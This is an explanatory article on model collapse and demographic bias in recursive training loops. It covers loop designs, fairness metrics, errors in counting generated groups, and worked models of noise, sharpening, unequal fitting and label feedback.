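# How demographic bias changes when AI models are trained on synthetic data over successive generations

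## How the training loops are built and how bias in them is measured

Many of the examples that machine-learning models learn from now come from other models. These model-made images, text and labels are called synthetic data. Developers make some of them on purpose. Van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023) explain in *Beyond Privacy* that synthetic data can stand in for real data that are private, scarce or short of people from some group. Other synthetic data enter a training set by accident, when a developer gathers pictures from the web without knowing that a model made some of them.

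When each model's output goes into the training data of the next, the process becomes a loop, and demographic bias can change from one round to the next. Women, older people or members of an ethnic minority may appear less often in the images generated in each round. Models may also start making more mistakes about them than about other people. Researchers study these changes by building small loops and measuring bias after every round.

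The experiments use two kinds of model. A classifier assigns a label, such as "smiling", to an input, such as a photograph. A generator produces new examples that resemble its training data. Both store what they have learned in weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A generation is one round of the loop, in which a model trains on data produced wholly or partly by the previous model. Numbering usually starts at generation 0, in which the model trains on real data. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that researchers use to divide people into groups for comparison.

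Much of the work grew out of research on model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and is often far less varied. The early stage matters most for demographic bias, because a small group can be among the rare cases, and a model can lose it while its average performance still looks good.

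### Designs of the loop

The simplest design is the full-replacement loop. Generation 1 learns only from what generation 0 produced, generation 2 only from what generation 1 produced, and the original data never return. Shumailov and colleagues write the general case as a recipe for the next dataset:

next dataset = α × output of the newest model + β × data the previous generation used + γ × original data

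The three proportions add up to 1. Full replacement sets α to 1 and the others to zero, which is the case their theorems cover. A mixed loop gives every generation some real data, for instance by setting γ above zero. In their experiment with a small language model, keeping a random 10% of the original text in each round led to only minor degradation, less than with no original text. The runs with original text also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of keeping that text.

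In one kind of mixed loop, each round adds its synthetic data to everything already collected, so the real data become a smaller fraction of the total but never disappear. If each round adds as much synthetic data as there was real data at the start, real data make up a tenth of the total after nine rounds. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), theory predicts that full replacement will inevitably lose variance, whatever the model's capacity, while accumulation will remain stable in the long run. The prediction about accumulation is disputed, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulation only delays the collapse.

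Part of this dispute is about what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions of the term, some of them in conflict. They give the example of an image generator whose error score doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another concluded from the same graph that accumulation had avoided collapse because the error did not grow without limit. Levelling off can still leave a demographic group worse off, since its share of the data might settle at half its former size.

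Schaeffer and colleagues also object that full replacement is unrealistic, since the leading AI laboratories do not delete their data after every model. That seems right, so full-replacement experiments are better evidence of what the mechanism can do than of what will happen to commercial models. The demographic concern remains, though, because they also consider the loss of rare data a real threat and note that it can disproportionately affect marginalised groups.

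Including real data does not always protect a group. In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot ran some loops on an even mixture of synthetic and real examples, but let the previous classifier influence which real examples were included. The more often that classifier gave a group the unfavourable label, the more members of the group with that label appeared in the next real sample. This procedure simulates people leaving a service that works badly for them and so disappearing from its data. The real half of a training set can therefore be either unaffected by the loop or already skewed by it.

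In a label loop, the inputs stay the same and only the labels come from the previous model. For example, a bank might record its model's predictions of who will repay a loan as though they were facts, then train the next model on those records. Wyllie and colleagues reproduce this loop experimentally with images from a single generator that they never retrain. A fixed annotating model labels the images for the first classifier, and each classifier then labels them for its successor. They also run chains of generators in which the images deteriorate too, with labels from either the fixed annotator or the previous classifier. Comparing these setups helps to separate damage to the images from damage to the labels.

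Designs also differ in which weights each generation starts from. Wyllie and colleagues train a new model in every generation. Large language models cost too much for that, so Shumailov and colleagues began each round with a pre-trained model and fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on the latest synthetic text. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) also starts every generation from the same base model. Alternatively, each generation can continue from the previous generation's weights; *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists recursive fine-tuning as one form of the loop.

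When each generation starts from fresh weights, bias acquired in one generation can reach the next only through the data. If the weights carry over, bias can also pass through them, and the final measurements alone will not show which route it took. Resetting to a common base reintroduces any bias in that base every generation. Shumailov and colleagues' models deteriorated despite such resets, although they considered that resetting might keep the models close to their starting point.

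### Two kinds of bias

Bias in these loops can mean that a group is disappearing from the data, or that a classifier treats its members worse than others. Van Breugel and van der Schaar distinguish these as representation and algorithmic fairness. They also warn that a model trained on a synthetic dataset that looks fair can still make unfair predictions, which applies to every loop.

Four bias measures cover most cases, and all of them can be computed from one hypothetical table. In it, a classifier decides on loans for 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Approval is the positive prediction.

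| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 360 | 40 | 120 | 280 | 800 |
| Group B | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 200 |

Group share is the fraction of a dataset, or of a model's output, that belongs to a group. For group B it is 200/1,000, or 0.20.

The demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. If a classifier approves 480 of 800 applicants from group A (0.60) and 90 of 200 from group B (0.45), the difference is 0.15.

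The equal opportunity gap is the difference between two groups' true positive rates. A group's true positive rate is the share of people whose true outcome is positive that the classifier also predicts as positive. For example, if a classifier approves loans for 360 of the 400 applicants in group A who would repay (0.90) and 80 of the 100 in group B who would repay (0.80), the gap is 0.10. With more than two classes, as when a model predicts a person's occupation, researchers can compute a gap for each class.

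The equalized odds difference also accounts for people who should not receive the positive prediction. The classifier wrongly approves 120 of 400 defaulters in group A (0.30) and 10 of 100 in group B (0.10), so the false positive rates differ by 0.20. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate, which here is max(0.10, 0.20) = 0.20.

If half of group B vanishes from the data, evenly across the four columns, its share drops from 200/1,000 to 100/900, or about 0.11. Every rate in the preceding paragraphs stays the same, so the three fairness differences do not change. If instead all 1,000 applicants remain and the classifier refuses 20 more of the group B applicants who would repay, group B's share stays at 0.20, but the equal opportunity gap rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the equalized odds difference also becomes 0.30, and the demographic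 parity difference rises to 0.25. A label loop can produce this second pattern because its inputs never change. A study that reports only one of these two kinds of bias has therefore not measured the other, although the two may well reinforce each other in practice.

The fairness differences can also give conflicting results. If half of group A and a fifth of group B would repay, a classifier that made no mistakes would have an equalized odds difference of zero but a demographic parity difference of 0.30. Which measure is more appropriate depends on whether the recorded repayments are accepted as a fair standard. Wyllie and colleagues point out that equalized odds takes the "correct" labels from a dataset that may itself be biased. A deliberate attempt to correct that bias can then increase the equalized odds difference, as if the classifier had become less fair.

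A small difference may also mean that the classifier has stopped distinguishing between people. If it approves everybody, the true and false positive rates are 1 for both groups, so all three differences are zero. Wyllie and colleagues observed this in a chain of image generators whose classifiers ended up predicting only the positive label. Fairness figures from late generations therefore need to be read alongside accuracy. The differences are also absolute values, so they don't show which group is favoured. If a gap closes and then reopens in the other group's favour, its value can be the same as before.

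Measured bias also depends on whose labels count as correct. Wyllie and colleagues score their classifiers on held-out data from the original dataset, but they also score each one against the labels of its immediate predecessor, as a developer who did not know about the loop might do. In their label loop on coloured handwritten digits, the equalized odds difference stayed below 0.06 on average between neighbouring generations but climbed above 0.2 against the original labels. Comparing neighbouring generations missed the accumulated bias because each predecessor's labels already contained errors from earlier generations.

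### Counting groups in generated images

Group share is the easiest of the four measures to calculate for a real dataset with recorded attributes. But generated faces do not belong to real people, and the generator does not usually label them by sex or race. Researchers therefore run the images through an attribute classifier, a second model that predicts the sensitive attribute, and count the predictions for each group. Wyllie and colleagues do this with 1,000 images per generation.

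The attribute classifier makes mistakes, and they enter the count in a simple way. Let *p* be the true share of images that show the group. Of these, the classifier assigns a fraction equal to its true positive rate (TPR) to the group, which contributes *p* × TPR to the count. The remaining 1 − *p* of the images do not show the group, but the classifier wrongly assigns a fraction of them equal to its false positive rate (FPR). Adding the two contributions gives

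observed share = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The rates here describe the attribute classifier, not the loan decisions above. The second formula works only if TPR and FPR differ, because if they were equal, the classifier's predictions would carry no information about the group.

If a group's true share is 0.20 and an attribute classifier has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05, the observed share is 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. If the true share halves to 0.10, the observed share falls only to 0.135. With fixed error rates, the classifier multiplies every real change by TPR − FPR, here 0.85. A group that had disappeared from the images would still appear to make up 5% of them.

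A measured change at least has the right direction when the error rates are fixed, but it may not when they change, as the lower two rows of this table illustrate. The last column shows the values corrected with the original rates of 0.90 and 0.05.

| Situation | True share | TPR | FPR | Observed share | "Corrected" share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.220 | 0.200 |
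| Group halves, classifier unchanged | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.100 |
| Group stable, classifier misses more members | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.180 | 0.153 |
| Group halves, classifier worsens both ways | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.220 | 0.200 |

In the third row, the classifier's decline makes a group appear to shrink when it hasn't. In the fourth, a group loses half its members but its observed share stays the same. Correcting the shares with outdated rates doesn't fix either error.

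To check real attribute classifiers against something close to the truth, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, paid workers to label generated faces by hand. The workers labelled about 9,000 faces from each of two image generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image system. By hand count, women made up 64.2% of the faces from one of the generators, StyleGAN2. An attribute classifier with about 97% average accuracy put the figure at 61.0%. It recognised 94.7% of the women and 98.3% of the men, so the formula gives (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 0.638, close to the hand count. A weaker classifier found only 53.2% women, and the same correction raised its estimate to 63.6%.

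The correction method, CLEAM, also puts a confidence interval around the corrected share. For the 97% classifier, the corrected interval (0.629 to 0.646) contained the true value, but the uncorrected one (0.602 to 0.618) did not. For attributes with more than two values, the single equation becomes a set of simultaneous equations, one for each group, based on the rates at which the classifier mistakes each group for each of the others.

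The correction removes a systematic error but not sampling error. With 1,000 images and an observed share of 0.22, the 95% margin is about 2.6 percentage points either way, and dividing by 0.85 in the correction widens it to about 3. A two-point drop between neighbouring generations is therefore weak evidence of a real change, while a steady decline over ten generations is stronger evidence. Teo and colleagues criticise earlier work on fairer generators for a similar reason, because some published improvements were 2.35% or less, smaller than the 4.98% relative error they measured with their best classifier for the same attribute.

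Misclassification is less likely to account for large disparities. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of faces from eight image generators, measured how far the racial make-up of the images departed from a reference distribution. The distance ranged from 0.23 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper argues that only implausibly high and systematic misclassification could explain figures of that size. The same argument would support a finding that a group had almost disappeared, but not a finding of slight drift.

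When researchers have to guess the demographic attribute of the people being classified, wrong guesses can distort the other fairness measures too. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (2022) shows this on simulated data. The attribute classifier was wrong only about 4% of the time, but all its errors were in the same direction. A standard adjustment meant to equalise error rates widened the original classifier's gap in false positive rates when it was applied using the predicted groups. Evaluating an attribute classifier therefore requires its error rates for each group, not just its total accuracy.

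All such corrections depend on knowing those rates for the images being measured. Teo and colleagues measured them on real photographs and checked that they held for generated images. For StyleGAN2, the classifier recognised 94.7% of women in real photographs and 94.0% in generated ones, and the rate for men hardly differed. But these were good generators trained on real images, not on the output of earlier models. A face from the tenth generation of a full-replacement loop may be blurred, and the attribute classifier, which was trained on sharp pictures, must still assign it to a group. Wyllie and colleagues report that their fixed label annotator could no longer supply adequate labels once the images had moved far from the original data. They do not report this for their attribute classifier, but it was also trained on the original data, so there is reason to suspect the same weakness wherever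 the attribute depends on fine detail. Blurring should therefore affect the classification of a face's apparent age more than that of a digit's colour.

Checking a classifier on later generations requires images whose group is known. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gets them by prompting. Its test set consists of 1,832 faces from generated images whose prompts gave every person in an image the same race and gender. Three attribute classifiers agreed closely on the gender of these faces, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, however, because classifiers trained on similar photographs may fail on the same faces. The method also relies on the generator following its prompt, which is doubtful once the generator has begun to lose the group. The slower but dependable alternative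 is to have people label a sample from every generation, recompute the TPR and FPR each time, and exclude images whose group nobody can identify.

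## Why a group's share can shrink from one generation to the next

Counting the groups in each generation shows whether a share has changed, but not why. Three possible causes are simple enough to calculate. The first is sampling noise. Each generator learns from a finite batch of examples, and the mix of groups in that batch varies by chance. The second is sharpening, a model's tendency to produce common outcomes more often, and rare ones less often, than they occur in its training data. The third is unequal fitting, in which a generator depicts some groups worse than others and passes the errors on. These causes act at very different speeds, and real data protect against some better than others.

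### Sampling noise

A group's share can change by chance even if every generator copies the frequencies in its training data exactly. If 10% of the first generator's training images show a certain group, each image it produces has a 10% chance of showing that group. A batch of 1,000 such images would contain 100 of the group on average, but it might contain 93 or 108. A generator trained on that batch would then reproduce a share of 9.3% or 10.8%, because nothing in its data records the original 10%.

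If *p* is the current share, the number of images of the group follows a binomial distribution, so

expected next share = *p*

variance of the next share = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

In the example, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9/1,000 = 0.00009, so the standard deviation is about one percentage point. The share stays the same on average, but once it reaches zero, the generator can't produce the group again, and once it reaches 100%, the generator can't produce anyone else. Every chain of generations eventually ends in one of these two ways. Because the expected share is always *p*, a fraction *p* of chains must end at 100% and the remaining 1 − *p* at zero. A group that starts with a tenth of the data therefore disappears in nine chains out of ten, even though no step is biased against it.

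Population geneticists have studied this process since the 1930s as the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that the match is exact for a simple text generator that learns only how often each word occurs. The model also provides an estimate of how long a loss takes. Runge, Liehrmann and Spinga (2022), in *Exponential Integral Solutions for Fixation Time in Wright-Fisher Model With Selection*, give the classic approximation:

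expected generations until one group is gone ≈ −2*n*[*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)]

For *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.1, this comes to about 650 generations. The time is proportional to *n*, and most real training sets are far larger than 1,000.

Loop experiments often stop after five to fifteen generations, which is far too few for noise alone to eliminate a group of this size. Noise can still move the group's share, because over ten generations the variance grows to almost ten times that of a single generation. That makes the standard deviation three percentage points, so one chain could easily end at 7% and another at 13%. A three-point decline in a single chain is therefore weak evidence of bias. If most of several repeated chains showed the same decline, something other than noise would have to explain it.

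Very small groups are more likely to disappear. The chance that a group with share *p* is absent from a batch of *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. In a batch of 1,000, this is negligible for a 10% group but 37% for a 0.1% group. Combining attributes quickly produces groups this small. If three independent attributes each have a share of 10%, only 0.1% of people have all three. By the formula above, such a group lasts about 16 generations. When there are many small groups, the first loss comes sooner. *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (2025) derives the timing of that first loss and finds that it coincided with the onset of collapse in a simple self-training experiment.

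Some real models follow this arithmetic closely. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained word-trigram models, which choose each word from the two before it, on their own output for twelve generations. The training texts lost about four-fifths of their rare words. A calculation based on chance alone, with nothing fitted to the results, predicted the surviving fraction to within 0.03 at every generation. A model that only copies frequencies would lose a rare demographic group in the same way.

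Neural networks can collapse faster or more slowly than the calculation predicts. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) ran several kinds through the same loop. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they collapsed more slowly than expected from chance. An image autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild pictures, concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster. A group's chance of keeping its share therefore depends partly on the type of model that generates the data.

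### Sharpening

A simple way to model sharpening uses the odds of the majority, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the majority's share. Each generation multiplies the logarithm of these odds by a factor *k*:

ln[*p*′/(1 − *p*′)] = *k* × ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

With *k* = 1 the generator copies the shares exactly, with *k* above 1 it widens the gaps between them, and with *k* below 1 it narrows the gaps. This is an illustrative model, and real generators need not have a constant *k*. Changing *k* is equivalent to changing a common setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a generator favours its most likely outputs. Gilestro reproduced the autoencoder's faster collapse by adding a temperature to the chance model. A *k* of 1.2 corresponds to a temperature of about 0.83, and a temperature of 1 leaves the shares unchanged.

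Suppose the majority starts with a 60% share, which corresponds to odds of 1.5 and log-odds of 0.405. With *k* = 1.2, one generation raises the log-odds to 0.487, a share of 61.9%. An experimenter couldn't reliably detect that change by counting 1,000 images. But after five generations the log-odds are 0.405 × 1.2⁵ = 1.009, and the share is about 73%. After ten generations the share is 92%, and it continues to rise toward 100%.

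A smaller minority disappears faster. If the minority starts at 10%, the same factor cuts its share to 6.7% after one generation and 0.4% after five. Noise alone would take hundreds of generations to remove the same group from a dataset of 1,000 examples.

Sharpening doesn't change an exact 50:50 split, because its log-odds are zero, but sampling noise soon shifts the split. In a batch of 1,000, a typical chance deviation is 1.6 percentage points, and ten generations of sharpening turn 51.6% into about 60%. Which group comes to dominate an initially balanced dataset may therefore depend on chance in the first few batches.

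Developers often sharpen because typical outputs tend to look better. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied this with a setting λ, where 1 means ordinary sampling and lower values keep the output closer to the most typical examples. In full-replacement loops with faces and handwritten digits, lower values preserved the quality of individual images but made variety disappear faster. In their simplest case, a bell curve fitted repeatedly to its own samples, each round multiplies the expected variance by λ, so λ = 0.7 leaves about 17% after five rounds. Their sharpened digits still looked realistic after ten generations, although little more than one version of each digit remained. Realistic images are therefore not evidence that every group has survived. A label loop sharpens in an extreme way if it always records the most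 likely label instead of drawing one at random according to the model's probabilities.

Sharpening can also come from settings that developers choose for speed or quality, without considering demographics. The clearest evidence concerns diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and using a procedure called a sampler to remove it in steps. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) kept the trained models fixed and changed only the sampler's settings. Two of their training sets contained strong artificial patterns. In one, each digit usually appeared in a particular colour. In the other, a set of faces, nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The researchers measured how many generated images followed the pattern in the training set.

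One setting was guidance, which exaggerates the difference between what the model would draw for a given request and what it would draw without one. Stronger guidance made more images follow the pattern. The proportion was lower than in the training data with weak guidance and few steps, and higher with strong guidance. Changing the number of steps alone moved the proportion from 46% to 74% in one digit experiment, with little visible change in quality. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a portrait of a lawyer, the proportion that matched the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps, so the share of exceptions fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. In the model above, this is a change in the log-odds by a factor of about 1.5, which makes the assumed 1.2 look modest.

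That factor compares two settings with each other, not the output with the training data. Roos and colleagues had no reliable figure for the share of male lawyers in Stable Diffusion's training data, so they could not tell whether the model amplified the stereotype or merely repeated it. They also cite Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), who found that much of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification of gender stereotypes came from comparing short prompts with the much more detailed captions in its training set. Some amplification remained after they accounted for this difference. The results for the artificial face dataset are also harder to interpret than those for digits, because the paper gives the strength of the dataset's pattern as 95% in some places and 99.5% in others. Nobody retrained a model on these images, so the experiments measure a single step of a loop, but a developer who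 used the same settings in every generation would apply the same push each time.

One of these experiments contradicts the log-odds model's assumption that sharpening always favours the most common outcome. With ten digit colours and very strong guidance, the usual colours of the digits 0 to 5 became more common, while those of 6 to 9 became rarer. Roos and colleagues explain that guidance pushes images away from the average of the whole dataset. Grey, the usual colour of the digit 9, lies in the middle of the colour range, so guidance removed it from the images of 9. A group's share can therefore depend on what the group looks like as well as how common it is.

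### Unequal fitting

A generator may have seen too few examples of a group to depict it well, or the group's features may be harder to learn. Suppose that it depicts group A well every time but makes an unusable image for one in ten members of group B, and that the developer discards unusable images. The odds of group B then change by a constant factor in each generation:

new odds of B = old odds of B × (usable fraction of B / usable fraction of A)

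If group B starts at 10%, its odds are 1/9. Multiplying them by 0.9 ten times reduces its share to 3.7%. Runge and colleagues use the same formula for natural selection, where carriers of one gene survive slightly more often than others.

Sharpening multiplies the log-odds, whereas unequal fitting adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Unequal fitting can therefore shift a 50:50 split even without noise, and it would shrink the larger group if the generator had trouble fitting that group. If repeated chains start from a balanced dataset, a decline in the same group every time would suggest unequal fitting, while declines in different groups would make sharpened noise more likely.

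Errors can also turn images of one group into images of another. Suppose 5% of each group's images come out looking like the other group. A 10% minority loses half a percentage point and gains 4.5 points from the majority, so its share rises to 14%. Such errors would shrink this minority only if its error rate were more than nine times the majority's.

Le's experiments include a clear case of unequal fitting, although with words instead of people. A small neural network that wrote one character at a time misspelled most rare words in its first generation. A misspelled word is missing from the next training text, so the next model can't learn it. After six generations, the training text contained only 4% of the original rare words. The word-trigram models, which can't misspell words, still had about 20% after twelve generations.

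Models can also pass on errors that don't change the group's share. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of face generators on one another's output and found that a faint cross-hatched pattern grew stronger with each generation. If such flaws affected one group more than another, counting faces would not reveal the difference, but a classifier trained on those faces might make more mistakes about real members of the group. Poor fitting can therefore cause both kinds of bias described earlier, and a group that shrinks is probably harder for the next model to learn.

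### How keeping or accumulating real data changes the outcome

If a fraction *r* of every training set consists of real data, the majority's share follows a modified rule:

next share = *r* × real share + (1 − *r*) × share in the generator's output

If the majority again makes up 60% of the real data, the sharpening factor is again 1.2, and real data make up half of each training set, the majority's share of the training set settles near 62%. At that point the generator's output is about 65% majority, and averaging it with the 60% in the real data gives about 62% again. Sharpening still raises the majority's share in every generation, but mixing in real data lowers it by the same amount.

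The table shows the results of the same reasoning for all three causes. Each cell gives the value after ten generations, with the long-run value in brackets. The noise column gives the standard deviation of a 10% group's share. It assumes training sets of 1,000 examples, except under accumulation, which starts with 1,000 real examples and adds 1,000 synthetic ones each round. The last two columns give shares of the training set and exclude noise.

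| Loop | Noise: spread around a 10% share | Sharpening: a 60% majority | Unequal fitting: a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 3.0 points (one group vanishes) | 92% (100%) | 3.7% (0%) |
| 10% fresh real data | 2.0 points (2.2 points) | 80% (90%) | 6.0% (5.4%) |
| 50% fresh real data | 1.1 points (1.1 points) | 62% (62%) | 9.2% (9.2%) |
| Accumulation | 0.7 points (0.8 points) | 65% (100%, very slowly) | 8.3% (0%, very slowly) |

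Accumulation works best against noise. Each new batch is a smaller part of the growing pool, so its random error matters less, and the total error stays bounded however long the loop runs. Accumulation only slows the change caused by sharpening and unequal fitting. The majority would need about 170 generations to reach the 73% share that it reaches in five under full replacement. That delay may be enough for any practical purpose, but in this model the majority's share keeps rising toward 100%.

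This helps to explain why studies of accumulation have reached such different conclusions. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that accumulation avoids collapse. Le has since confirmed this with the word-trigram models. After twelve generations, the accumulated text had lost no rare words, because it still included the original text. The models' error on human writing nevertheless grew by a factor of 1.3 or 1.4, compared with 4.1 to 7.7 under full replacement. Similarly, accumulation guarantees that a demographic group stays in the data, but not that it keeps its share.

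Later and parallel work has also qualified the 2024 result. Alemohammad and colleagues found that adding the same fixed set of real images to each round only delayed the loss of quality or variety, while adding enough fresh real images prevented it. Training on an ever-growing pool also takes more compute each round. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues (2025) in which each generation trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, and quality declined slowly.

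In Liu and Han's own experiment, real data slowed a change that had a clear direction. They repeatedly retrained eight language models on a shared pool of the models' text. In every version of the loop, the models used fewer common words such as "the" and "of" in each generation, which chance alone would not produce. When human text was added to the pool, the models changed in much the same way but more slowly. After five generations, they were about 0.7 generations behind a comparison group without human text when a quarter of the pool was human, and about 1.7 behind when half was. Each human-text version ran only once, and five generations are too few to tell whether the change would have stopped. The later chest X-ray experiments directly measure how real data affects demographic groups.

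How much real data a training loop needs depends on why the group's share is shrinking. When the cause is noise, Gilestro shows that the number of real examples in each generation matters and their proportion hardly does, as long as they are a small minority. He measures diversity as the probability that two randomly chosen items differ. One fresh real example per generation preserves two-thirds of the original diversity and ten preserve 95%, whether the rest of the training set contains 200 examples or two million.

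That 95% is less reassuring for a small group than it sounds. In the same model, if a group's true share is 10% and each generation includes ten real examples, the group's share varies around 10% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, so the group would often be close to disappearing. With about 100 real examples per generation, the standard deviation falls to roughly two points.

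Under sharpening, the formula for a group's next share includes the fraction of real data, *r*, but not the size of the training set. Ten real examples among two million synthetic ones would control noise fairly well but barely counteract sharpening. At a sharpening factor of 1.2, real data must make up more than a sixth of each training set to keep even a balanced dataset balanced, because below that level sharpening enlarges any chance imbalance faster than the real data correct it. Gilestro's results with an image autoencoder are at least consistent with a greater need for real data under sharpening. Without real data, the autoencoder's output went from thirty kinds of handwritten digit to one within fifteen generations. It needed about 10% real data to keep all thirty, twice the proportion that sufficed in his chance-only simulation.

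Real data can also restore a group that has vanished from a generator's output, but only if the data include that group. Gilestro found that a simulated loop never recovered its lost items once its own collapsed output became the new reference. Even uncollapsed data may contain too few examples of a small group. A group that makes up one in 10,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing in a random sample of 10,000 real examples. Choosing the real examples deliberately is more efficient. When Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and used all the available real data on one of them, about half of that topic's rare items survived. When the same amount of real data was spread over all ten topics, 7% did.

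## Gender bias when a model's predictions become training labels

Bias can also grow in a label loop, where the model supplies only the labels. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) gave an early formal analysis of such loops and tested it on photographs and text. Their motivating example is an image-tagging service. Some people tag their photos by hand before posting them, while others accept a model's suggested tags. The developer later collects these photos from the web to train an updated model. If the old model tended to tag female doctors as nurses, the new one is trained on those wrong tags.

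The formal version of the loop has three steps:

1. The developer trains a first model on *n*₀ examples with human labels.
2. People label *m* new examples, and the current model labels another *k*.
3. Both batches join the existing data, and the developer trains the next model on everything collected so far. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.

This is a mixed loop with accumulation, but fresh human labels arrive in every round. The inputs always come from the same distribution, so the model affects how people tag photos but not which photos they take.

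Taori and Hashimoto track bias with a statistic φ(*x*, *y*), which assigns a number to an input *x* and its label *y*. For gender bias, φ is 1 if the label is female and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of female labels. Bias amplification is the absolute difference between the average of φ under human labels and its average under the model's labels for the same kind of input. Because the difference is absolute, a model that produces less of something harmful than people do has also "amplified" bias.

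### Choosing the likelier label or drawing one at random

Suppose 100 photos of healthcare workers look alike to a model, and people have labelled 60 of them "nurse" and 40 "doctor". The model correctly learns that each such photo has a 60% chance of showing a nurse. It then has to label 100 more photos like these.

If the model always chooses the more likely label, it labels all 100 new photos "nurse", even though it gives that label only a 60% probability. The combined dataset is then 80% nurses. If four-fifths of all later labels also come from such a model and the rest from people, the nurses' share of the data approaches 92%. If the model instead draws each label at random with its learned probabilities, it labels about 60 of the new photos "nurse", and the data stay at 60/40 apart from sampling noise.

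Developers have a good reason to prefer the likelier label, because it is correct for 60% of photos, while a label drawn at random with 60/40 odds is correct for only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). But always choosing the likelier label is an extreme case of sharpening, so it does more damage to the dataset as a whole than drawing labels at random.

Some classifiers preserve the proportions in their training labels even though they always output their top choice. Taori and Hashimoto base this claim on a conjecture by Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), called distributional generalization, about networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. Such a network memorises that one ambiguous photo was labelled "nurse" and a similar one "doctor". It then behaves much like a rule that copies the label of the most similar training photo. That rule never draws at random, but over many new photos it outputs "nurse"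 about 60% of the time. The conjecture applies only when the network can reliably recognise the groups of inputs on which the bias statistic depends.

### The bound on bias amplification

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if its models reproduce the bias of their training data to within an error δ. For a model trained on *n* examples, the average of φ under the model's predictions must differ from its average under the training distribution by at most δ, in expectation. "Uniformly" means that this must hold however the inputs are labelled, which is necessary because the labels change in each round of the loop. The first version of *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) called this condition "consistent calibration".

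Slightly rearranged, their bound after *t* rounds is

bias amplification ≤ δ × [1 + (*k*/*m*) × (1 − *R*)]

*R* = (1 − *m*/*n*₁)(1 − *m*/*n*₂) … (1 − *m*/*n*ₜ)

Here δ is the faithfulness error at the initial dataset size, *m* and *k* are the numbers of human and model labels added per round, and *n*₁ to *n*ₜ are the sizes of the growing dataset. *R* starts at 1 and shrinks as human labels arrive, so the bound rises toward a ceiling that holds for any number of rounds:

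bias amplification ≤ δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

Let *b* be the excess bias in the collected data. In each new batch, the *m* human labels have no excess, and the *k* model labels have at most *b* + δ. The excess stops growing when the new batch is no more biased than the existing data, which happens when *k*(*b* + δ)/(*m* + *k*) = *b*, or *b* = *k*δ/*m*. The model trained on those data can add another δ, so the ceiling is δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

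Suppose δ is two percentage points, the first dataset has 50,000 examples and each round adds 5,000. If the model labels 80% of the new examples, the ceiling is five times δ, or 10 points, although the bound after 90 rounds is 4.9 points. If it labels half, the ceiling is 4 points and the bound after 90 rounds is 3.4 points. If it labels 95%, the ceiling is 40 points, and if it labels all of them, there is no ceiling.

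*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses the same growing dataset in the ideal case, where each model learns its data perfectly and samples its output. Any distortion in the initial data then fades slowly. After many rounds, it shrinks in proportion to *t*^(−*r*), where *t* is the number of rounds and *r* is the human share of new data. Halving the distortion means multiplying the total number of rounds by 4 if *r* is 50%, and by 32 if *r* is 20%.

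Besides faithfulness, the bound assumes that the error δ does not grow with the dataset, that people keep labelling in the same way, and that the inputs do not change. The proof also assumes that each round draws a completely new dataset with the right mixture of labels, whereas the experiments keep the old examples. The bound applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can exceed it.

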